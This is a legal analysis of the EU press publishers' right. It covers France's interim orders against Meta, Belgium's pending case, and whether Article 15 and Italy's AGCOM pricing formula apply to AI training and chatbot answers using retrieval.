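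Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook earns €1 billion in France and that use would fall by 0.5% without previews. The previews are then worth €5 million. If ordinary users' posts account for 10% of that, or €500,000, and Apig's members account for 40% of the €500,000, the starting figure is €200,000.

This method is meant to measure what Meta would lose, unlike AGCOM's formula. But Meta removed only the previews, not the news, so the test cannot show what Facebook would lose if the articles disappeared. Two weeks is also a short time for people to change their habits. Still, the result is some evidence that previews are valuable to Meta. It is hard to reconcile with Eisenach's finding that previews reduce the feed's advertising revenue, unless they lead people to open Facebook more often but leave sooner.

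Meta multiplied its figure by a "good faith adjustment" whose size it never justified. Its first offer was still 70% to 80% below the total under the old deal. Its second offer used the same method with some figures changed. For the third and fourth, Meta dropped the test and started from the old licence for existing services. Apig rejected them all, and its members have received nothing for the period since 1 February 2025.

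Apig could check Meta's arithmetic but not the assumptions behind it. It waited more than nine months for figures on the French revenue of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and then received only ranges. After one meeting, Meta sent Apig its slides with the key figures blacked out, although Meta's staff had read those figures aloud at the meeting.

### The harm to publishers

Apig complained to the authority in September 2025. DVP, a collecting society that licenses rights for publishers and news agencies, had complained in July, after its own deal with Meta expired at the end of 2024. The authority ruled on both complaints on 8 July 2026.

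To order interim measures, the competition authority needed only to find that Meta's conduct was likely to be an abuse and was causing serious and immediate harm. It did not decide whether Meta had broken the law, which will take a full investigation. It considered Meta probably dominant in personal social networking, and thought Meta may have imposed unfair terms on publishers and circumvented the 2019 law by withholding information.

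The authority also relied on the Luxembourg judgment, issued less than two months earlier. Meta argued that its four offers proved its good faith. The authority answered that good faith also requires sharing information, and cited the Court's point that only platforms can know how much they earn from the articles.

On harm, the authority pointed out that the French press had lost about 5% of its advertising revenue each year from 2019 to 2024, while social networks' advertising revenue had grown by 18% a year. Meta replied that it had not caused the crisis and that it sent publishers little traffic. The authority thought that sending little traffic made things worse, because a search engine sends readers to newspapers' websites, where the newspapers can show them advertisements, while Meta tries to keep people on Facebook.

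The authority found support for this in AGCOM's formula, under which publishers receive more if the platform sends them less traffic, and noted that the Court of Justice had not questioned it. That is weak support, since nobody had asked the Court to review the calculation. The argument is reasonable, but it explains why Meta should pay for articles people read on Facebook, not how badly newspapers need the money. The authority redacted the sums in the old deal, so outsiders cannot tell whether losing that money threatens any newspaper's survival. Legally, it was enough that Meta's conduct made an existing crisis worse.

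### What France ordered Meta to do

Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2026) summarises four orders, which apply until the authority decides the full case or ends them early, for instance because the law changes:

1. Meta must negotiate in good faith over the use of the articles since the beginning of 2025.
2. It must supply the necessary information within 15 days.
3. It must not make the publishers' content less visible or display it less well during the talks.
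4. It must report regularly to the authority on its compliance.

The information includes the revenue of each of Meta's social networks in France and two years of monthly figures for views, clicks and interactions. Meta must also provide totals for all content on its services, so that publishers can work out their share. AGCOM had asked for Meta's total Italian revenue in 2024, and the Italian courts blocked the request. The French order is more useful for checking Meta's estimates, but more open to the objection that it demands more than necessary.

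Italy protects a publisher's visibility only in search results. The French order covers all of Meta's services and every kind of post, including newspapers' own posts and text that users copy from articles. Meta can still change its services, but not in ways that harm the publishers.

The authority also avoided the argument over confidentiality that had delayed the GEDI case. It made Apig extend the old agreement to the new data instead of telling the parties to negotiate a new one, which could have taken months.

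The Autorité de la concurrence refused Apig's requests to make Meta keep paying the old annual sum during the talks and reach a deal within three months. It said that it could not force anyone to agree, and that fixing even a temporary price would prejudge the negotiations. These refusals keep the order well within the Court's conditions, but they also let Meta hold on to the money while the talks continue.

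Meta appealed on 6 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Paris Court of Appeal rejected its appeals on 29 October. The court agreed that Meta's way of calculating payments "may constitute an abuse of a dominant position", as Reuters' *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026) reported. Meta said it was considering its next steps but would comply and negotiate in good faith. Neither side has announced a deal.

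### Civil courts and collective licensing

French publishers can also ask the civil courts for data without having to show that the platform is dominant, which is useful against smaller networks. In September 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal held that X, formerly Twitter, had to pay for the news agency AFP's content and supply the information needed to calculate the payment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Press Publishers’ Right*. In a parallel case, the court upheld an order requiring X to give several leading newspapers its audience and advertising data, according to DDG's *Neighbouring Rights for the Press* (2025).

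The competition authority cited the AFP ruling to counter Meta's argument that publishers license their posts by accepting Facebook's terms. The Court of Justice has since confirmed that publishers may give permission for free. That is compatible with the authority's position, because a dominant platform may still abuse its dominance if it makes free permission a condition of having an account.

DVP represents more than 900 publications, according to its law firm, Gide. A village newspaper that joins the society does not have to hire anyone to analyse Facebook's data, and Meta cannot easily single it out for asking for money. Meta also gets to negotiate with one partner instead of hundreds.

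Collective licensing fits the Court's conditions as long as publishers can stay out or withdraw. A law that made every publisher license through a society, with no way to object, would take away their power to refuse a licence. Even a large society needs the platform to agree to a deal. The French society DVP did not reach its first agreement with Meta until June 2024, almost five years after France passed its law, and that agreement expired six months later.

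### France considers an Italian solution

The French parliament has concluded that the 2019 law needs a regulator. A bill sponsored by the deputy Erwan Balanant would give that role to Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms. Arcom could order platforms to hand over information and, if the talks failed, set the payment. One amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would let the regulator write the criteria, an idea explicitly taken from the Italian law.

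The National Assembly passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate amended it in June. A joint committee of the two chambers was due to meet in the autumn. In *Neighboring rights for the press*, Szczepanski (2026) suggested that the bill could become a test case for the EU's review of the directive.

Like AGCOM, France's Arcom could choose one side's offer or set its own figure, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. France would therefore face the question of whether a regulator's price can bind a platform, which the Court of Justice left open. The safest answer would be to state in the law that either the publisher or the platform may refuse to sign.

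France has notified its bill to the European Commission. Meta complained that Italy had not notified its rules, and would find that argument harder to use in France.

### Belgium's law before the Court of Justice

Belgium's law of June 2022 also provides for negotiations supervised by an administrative authority and requires platforms to give publishers information. Google, Meta and Spotify are among the companies that asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul it. That court referred the case, *Streamz and Others* (C-663/24), to the EU Court of Justice in October 2024, well before the Italian ruling.

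The companies argue that Belgium went beyond the directive, according to Stanciuc's report from the July 2026 hearing, *Big Tech fights Belgium's creator-pay law at EU court* (2026). Much of the dispute is about a different part of the law, which gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming and content-sharing services even after they have assigned their exclusive rights to a producer. Streaming services and record companies have more at stake in that part than newspapers do.

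Advocate General Szpunar delivered his Opinion on 19 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he relied on the Italian judgment and found that EU law does not, in principle, prevent Belgium from supervising negotiations between publishers and platforms. However, he considered some of the rules for authors and performers contrary to EU law. The Court has not yet given judgment. Once it does, the Constitutional Court will decide whether to annul any of the law.

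For publishers, the Italian ruling has already answered, in general, whether Belgium may appoint an authority and require data. Szpunar would add that platforms need only supply necessary information and that publishers must keep it confidential. He also repeated that both sides must be free not to sign a contract. If the Court adopts this point, it will rule out the binding price that its Italian judgment arguably left possible.

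The most valuable part of the Opinion for Meta may be Szpunar's view that Article 15 does not apply when publishers themselves put their articles on an online service. But if a platform reuses something the publisher has already put online, he regards this as a separate use that needs permission.

Both Meta and AGCOM can quote this in their dispute over GEDI's posts. Szpunar's distinction is easy to apply to a search engine that copies an extract from a newspaper's website, but much harder to apply when Facebook recommends a newspaper's post to somebody who doesn't follow the newspaper.

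AGCOM based its entire sum for GEDI on such posts, and the French authority thought it unreasonable to exclude them from the talks on principle. If the Court of Justice decides that recommending a post is not a separate use, Meta could owe publishers in all three countries much less, however well those countries' procedures work.

### Which approach works best for publishers

| Approach | What publishers can get | Main weakness | Risk under the Court's conditions |
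|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's regulator | Data and a recommended sum | Meta can reject the sum | Low after the October 2026 judgment |
| French competition law | Data, protection during talks and possibly large fines | The authority will not set a price | Low, if it demands only necessary data |
| French civil courts | Data and a ruling that payment is due | Publishers have to bring lawsuits | Low |
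| Collective licensing | A joint deal | The platform can refuse to agree | Low, if publishers can opt out |
| France's planned regulator | Data and a sum | Parliament has not settled the text | Higher, if the sum binds platforms |

In France, Apig got its order 295 days after complaining, while GEDI waited 675 days for AGCOM's determination. But GEDI got a price, whereas Apig only got better conditions for negotiating one. If Meta and Apig still disagree once Apig has the data, the French authority cannot set the price.

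Competition law gives publishers much more leverage because the potential fines are larger. AGCOM can fine a platform up to 1% of its Italian turnover for withholding data. For Meta, that would be about €15 million, based on the €1.47 billion it earned from Italian advertising in 2022. French competition fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Meta's was about $201 billion in 2025, so the theoretical maximum is around $20 billion. No authority would impose a fine near that size for a dispute over newspaper articles, but the fines against Google show that France is willing to impose large ones.

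The French approach works only against companies that are probably dominant, and publishers have to persuade the competition authority that the situation is urgent. Publishers can use the Italian procedure against any platform that uses their articles. A country could combine the two, with a regulator suggesting a price and a competition authority punishing a dominant platform that refuses to negotiate seriously. France may have roughly this combination if it passes the Balanant bill.

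### Meta's objection that national rules fragment the market

Meta said in 2025 that Italy's law undermined the harmonisation of copyright across Europe, according to Foo and Meijer. The EU adopted the directive partly to give companies similar copyright rules across the EU. But Meta now has to prepare different data for Italy and France, calculate payments from different kinds of revenue, and follow different rules on displaying articles during talks. Smaller platforms with fewer lawyers would find this even harder.

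The Court ruled that countries may choose the procedure but not change the right, which is a good answer legally. A French newspaper and an Italian one can both forbid the same uses of their articles, even if they go to different authorities when talks fail. The practical burden is probably tolerable for a company as large as Meta, which can take much of the data for each country from the same internal systems.

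The answer works less well when authorities disagree about what the right covers. If Italian courts held that Facebook uses a newspaper's own posts when it recommends them, and Belgian courts held that it does not, the same post could earn a publisher money in Italy but not in Belgium. National discretion over procedure could not justify that difference. The Court of Justice would have to settle it, and the Belgian case gives it an early chance to do so.

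The EU could also replace the national procedures with a single one. Meta might like that less than its complaints suggest, because a common procedure would give publishers across the EU the means that Italian publishers now have to make Meta negotiate. In countries without a regulator or an active competition authority, publishers can currently do little more than sue.

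## Whether the ruling reaches AI training and AI answers

In *Meta v AGCOM*, the Lazio court asked about payment for articles that platforms display, not about artificial intelligence, and the Court of Justice of the European Union did not mention AI in the operative part of its answer. News coverage linked the ruling to AI, though. On the day of the judgment, Foo (2026) wrote in *Meta loses court fight over compensation to Italian publishers* that the case underscored a battle over the use of newspaper articles for AI training. The European Publishers Council called the decision crucial because AI companies increasingly use journalism, according to The Next Web.

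The judgment can still affect AI companies, because Article 15 applies to any online service provider that uses a press publication online. An AI company can copy a newspaper article to train a language model, or fetch it later to answer a user's question. Publishers have a much better case under Article 15 against fetching than against training.

### What developers copy in training

A developer usually copies texts into a data set, formats them, and processes them while training and testing the model (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The training software breaks each text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict the next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The finished model consists of those numbers, not a library of articles, but it can repeat passages from its training data. When a judge in Luxembourg asked about this risk, a lawyer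 for Google accepted that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

EU copyright law lets rightholders forbid even temporary copies, so a developer may need permission to train on a work even if nothing recognisable from it remains in the model. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argued that training may involve such copying. Szpunar (2026) concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that it does, but that EU law generally permits the copying under the text and data mining exception. He delivered the Opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice.

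### The text and data mining exception

The exception is in Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, which also created the press publishers' right. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A bank is mining text, for example, when it scans ten years of business news to see how often factories close after a merger.

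Training a language model fits this definition fairly well, since the software extracts patterns from text. But developers use those patterns to produce new text, which, unlike the bank's statistics, may compete with the articles. Szpunar therefore also applied the three-step test from international copyright law, and found that training passes. The test requires that exceptions be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rightholder's interests.

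Szpunar's own description of the market makes the second step look difficult. According to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), he accepts that developers already buy training licences and that free training would reduce the income from them. The best answer is probably that publishers who want to sell licences can opt out of the exception.

To opt out, a publisher must expressly reserve its rights. Under the directive, the appropriate way to do this for articles on a public website is by machine-readable means. The usual tool is a robots.txt file, which lists the bots the publisher does not want on its site and the pages they should avoid. A publisher can also put a reservation in a page's metadata or the site's terms and conditions, although it is less clear whether ordinary language counts as machine-readable. After a valid opt-out, a developer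 needs a licence to copy the articles for mining.

The opt-out does not make earlier copying unlawful, and a developer cannot easily remove one newspaper's influence from a finished model. A newspaper's robots.txt file also has no effect on copies of its articles on other websites. Even without an opt-out, developers must have lawful access to what they copy. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar would not let them collect texts from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

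In the United States, courts decide whether training is "fair use", a defence that depends on the facts of each case. Two lower courts had accepted it for AI training by July 2025, Verfassungsblog noted. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it for a company that had copied Westlaw's summaries of court decisions, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Third Circuit affirms copyright in Westlaw headnotes and rejects fair use defense*. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion and obtained final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That settlement does not decide whether developers may train on articles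 they obtained lawfully. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

### Why training differs from displaying a preview

Szpunar concluded that AI training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 does not cover it. Nobody reads the copy of an article in a training data set, whereas a link preview shows Facebook users part of an identifiable article, and they may then decide not to read the rest. If Szpunar is right, publishers cannot use the press publishers' right against training, and Article 43-bis gives AGCOM no power to set a price for training.

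The text of the directive provides an argument against him, because Article 4 applies the mining exception to the press publishers' right in Article 15. If mining could never be an online use, the legislature would have had no reason to include that right. He could reply that some mining takes place as part of an online service, for example when a media monitoring company analyses the day's articles for its customers. The reference to Article 15 would then have a purpose even if training falls outside that article.

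The press publishers' right would not help publishers much against AI training, because it lasts only two years. If a developer copied forty years of a newspaper's archive, Article 15 would no longer protect most of the articles. Copyright in the articles lasts much longer, but to rely on it the publisher has to show that the journalists transferred it.

Copyright is also territorial. A company that trains its models in the United States can argue that EU law does not apply to the copying, even if Europeans later use the model. That argument is much harder to make about a preview or a chatbot answer that appears on a screen in Italy.

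### The Hungarian case

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including an ad-supported one with free articles about Lake Balaton. It sued Google in a Budapest court over the chatbot Gemini, originally called Bard. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), it says Google infringed its press publishers' right between June 2023 and May 2024, and it does not claim copyright in the articles.

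The company's main example is an article of 21 July 2023 about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. The chatbot described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment, but the article contained none of this.

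The Hungarian court sent four questions to Luxembourg on 3 April 2025. William Fry, a law firm, and the Court's press release set them out. In substance, the Hungarian court asked:

1. Does a chatbot's answer make a press publication available to the public?
2. Does training a language model reproduce the works it learns from?
3. If so, does the text and data mining exception allow it?
4. Does the provider reproduce a publication when its chatbot gives an answer containing protected content?

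Google denied infringement. According to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, Google argued that the answers reached no new public because the articles were already free online. It also argued that any resemblance to the articles was incidental or the result of hallucination, meaning that the model had made things up. Google said that Gemini builds its answers from training data without storing or retrieving copies of the articles.

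That last claim does not fit well with the technology described in the Court's press release on the Opinion, the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When somebody asks a question, it searches the web, fetches relevant pages and gives their text to the language model to help it answer accurately. Szpunar presumed that Gemini had used Like Company's articles in this way, but the Hungarian court will have to establish what happened. The dolphin answer is poor evidence of retrieval because the pool it mentioned was invented, and a model given the article's text should have been less likely to invent one.

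Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, which made those questions hypothetical. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will rule on chatbot answers but not on training.

The Court has not yet decided the case. It held its hearing on 10 March 2026 and was still deliberating after the Opinion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

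### When an answer copies an article

Szpunar considers RAG an online use of a press publication, so he would apply Article 15 to AI answers. But the right protects only the way a publication expresses the news, and anyone may repeat the facts. He would find that a chatbot infringes the publisher's reproduction right in either of two situations:

- The chatbot got to the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall or another effective technical measure against access or scraping.
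- The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs to read the original.

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town bridge will close in March because inspectors found rust. If a chatbot asked about the bridge answers "The bridge will close in March because of rust", it has taken only facts, even though most people need nothing more. If it follows the article paragraph by paragraph and keeps the reporter's descriptions, it may infringe. Changing some of the words would not necessarily avoid infringement because, as Rijo points out, Szpunar does not accept that a paraphrase is always lawful.

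The Italian test for a very short extract depends only on whether people still need to read the article. If this test alone applied to a chatbot, the one-sentence answer about the bridge could require permission, which would come close to giving the newspaper a monopoly on the news. Szpunar avoids this by also requiring recognisable expression. Publishers can meet that requirement more easily with a Facebook preview, which repeats their own words, than with an answer that a model has written in new words.

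The rule on unlawful access helps newspapers with paywalls. If a chatbot gets around the paywall, the newspaper has a claim even if the answer contains only facts. Publishers can also use a robots.txt file to ask bots to stay away, but the file does not block them. It is less clear what happens if a bot ignores that request, because the AI company could argue that it had not circumvented anything.

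Szpunar would find that the provider also makes articles available to the public if its answers systematically reuse the articles' expression in this recognisable way. According to the CJEU press release, the provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A chatbot provider would find it harder than Meta to blame its users. Facebook users choose which articles to post, but people who ask a chatbot about the news usually let the provider's system find the articles and write the answer. The dolphin example is unusual because the user asked for a summary of a particular article.

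According to Rijo, Szpunar thought the dolphin answer probably did not infringe. Schrepel notes that Szpunar also thought Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures. Like Company could therefore lose its case even if it wins on the principle.

The same reasoning should apply to the AI summaries that search engines display above their links, since these are also generated from retrieved web pages. According to Digital Policy Alert, Like Company complained about Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as Gemini. A summary that gives three facts from three newspapers would probably be lawful, while one that closely retells a single long article might not be.

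If the Court agrees that RAG is an online use, an Italian newspaper could ask Google to negotiate over Gemini's answers under Article 43-bis, and AGCOM could set the price. But Google would owe nothing for answers that only report facts from articles it accessed lawfully. According to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), a ruling against Google could be a "lifeline" for online media that are losing traffic to AI summaries. This seems optimistic, because Google could adjust Gemini to write shorter answers in its own words, and publishers would then lose the same readers without being paid.

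### Whether publishers can really refuse

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. Szpunar rejected this. He observed that Google uses the same bots to index pages for its search engine and to collect them for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks the bots may disappear from search results. A publisher may therefore leave its site open so that readers can find it.

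Yet he also wrote that his interpretation leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that these two points are inconsistent. A publisher that blocks Google may lose the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another newspaper. He adds that the Opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined bargaining between publishers and Google. It also does not mention the investigation the European Commission had opened into the same conduct eleven months earlier.

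Schrepel's objection is convincing for ordinary news. Dozens of newspapers report an interest rate cut, and a chatbot needs only one of them. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation is in a stronger position, at least until its competitors repeat the facts. A smaller AI company without a search engine has less power over publishers, who can block its bot without losing search traffic.

Szpunar is also more optimistic about publishers here than he was in *Meta v AGCOM*, where he justified the Italian rules by publishers' dependence on a few near-monopolies. The cases do differ, because a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs news, while Facebook can do without it. But if Google can use its search engine to penalise publishers that refuse its terms, its Gemini negotiations raise much the same problem that led Italy to appoint a regulator.

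### Rosati's argument about payment without consent

Some proposals would let developers train AI models on protected works without permission if they paid the rightholders. Rosati argues that they are "devoid of legal foundation" because the Meta judgment confirmed that an exclusive right cannot be reduced to a claim to payment.

She is right about national laws. If Italy let developers train on any newspaper's articles for a fee set by AGCOM, even after the newspaper had opted out, it would take away a choice that EU law gives rightholders. Italy could not create a new copyright exception to allow this, because EU law limits countries to a closed list of exceptions.

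The argument is much weaker against the EU itself. Paragraph 62, which Rosati quotes, begins "Member States cannot transpose Article 15", and the operative part is about "national legislation". The Court was telling countries how to carry out a directive, which the EU legislature can amend. The legislature could enact an exception for AI training and require developers who rely on it to pay.

EU law already allows some uses of protected work without permission in return for payment. Private copying is one example. Another is radio, where record companies can collect money when stations play their released recordings but cannot stop them. Under the text and data mining exception, developers need neither permission nor payment unless the rightholder opts out. If the EU can allow training without payment, it is hard to see why it could never allow training on condition of payment.

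Rosati could reply that a compulsory scheme would remove the choice that the opt-out gives rightholders. This objection is serious because the Charter protects intellectual property against the EU legislature too, and any new exception would have to pass the three-step test. But it is a reason to examine a scheme's details, such as how much developers pay, and does not show that every scheme would fail. According to Schrepel, Szpunar himself recognised that a tariff may be preferable to individual licences when these are expensive to negotiate.

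Journalists would probably have a stronger legal objection to a compulsory scheme than publishers would. International copyright treaties protect journalists as authors, while the EU created the press publishers' right only recently and can more easily cut it back.

### Proposals for EU reform

The European Parliament is exploring whether to force AI developers to license protected works, according to CEPA, a policy institute. European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has maintained that the text and data mining exception covers AI training.

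The EU could force developers to license in two ways. It could require them to get permission before training, which would strengthen the exclusive right and raise none of Rosati's concerns. Or it could give developers a compulsory licence, under which rightholders are paid but cannot refuse the use. A newspaper that wants to keep its archive out of AI models would welcome a permission requirement and oppose a compulsory licence, while a small title that nobody would approach for a licence might prefer the guaranteed payment.

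Parliament cannot introduce either rule by itself, because only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation. The Commission could propose them as part of its review of the 2019 directive, but Virkkunen's position suggests that it may see little need to change the rules on training.

Stronger licensing duties might also help the largest AI companies, which can best afford to pay. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars with no stakeholder funding, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or receive a fair share of the money.

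### Applying Italy's data duty and formula to AI

Italy's duty to disclose data could work quite well for AI answers. A publisher would need to know how often the system retrieved its articles, what the answers contained and how many users clicked through. A chatbot provider can record which pages its system fetches, so it could supply better figures than Meta did for Facebook. Sharing the answers would be more delicate, because conversations with chatbots can be very private. AGCOM could ask for a random sample of answers without the users' names or questions, which would also make the request easier to defend as proportionate.

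As with Facebook, the provider could still withhold the data by denying that it uses the articles. It could argue that its answers contain only facts.

The Italian duty does not apply to AI training if training is not an online use. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may help a newspaper find out whether a developer collected text from its website, but it cannot show what the articles were worth.

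AGCOM's formula starts from advertising revenue, but many AI services earn most of their money from subscriptions and business customers, so there may be no advertising revenue to divide. For AI answers, AGCOM could instead start from total revenue and estimate how much of it comes from news.

Suppose a chatbot earns €500 million a year in Italy, 4% of its answers draw on news articles, and one newspaper supplies 10% of the articles it retrieves. The revenue attributable to the newspaper is then €2 million. If the chatbot sends the newspaper no visitors, the provider has no referral traffic to deduct and would owe €1 million at a rate of 50%. If payment is due only for answers that recognisably reuse the newspaper's expression, and a tenth of them do, the provider would owe €100,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the dispute over what counts as copying would affect the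 payment far more than the choice of rate.

The formula still works without referral traffic, which only counts as a deduction. Attributing revenue to individual articles is a bigger problem, and for training it is almost impossible. If AGCOM divided revenue in proportion to the amount of text, a newspaper that supplied 50 million words to a data set of 10 trillion would be credited with 0.0005% of the revenue. If the revenue were €1 billion, that would be €5,000, and at the maximum rate of 70% the newspaper would receive €3,500.

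A word count doesn't measure quality, and accurate, well-edited reporting may be worth much more to a developer than the same amount of text from random websites. But there is no agreed way to measure how much more, and the developer could leave out any one newspaper with hardly any effect on the model. A publisher with a valuable archive would probably do better to opt out and negotiate a lump sum for access to it.
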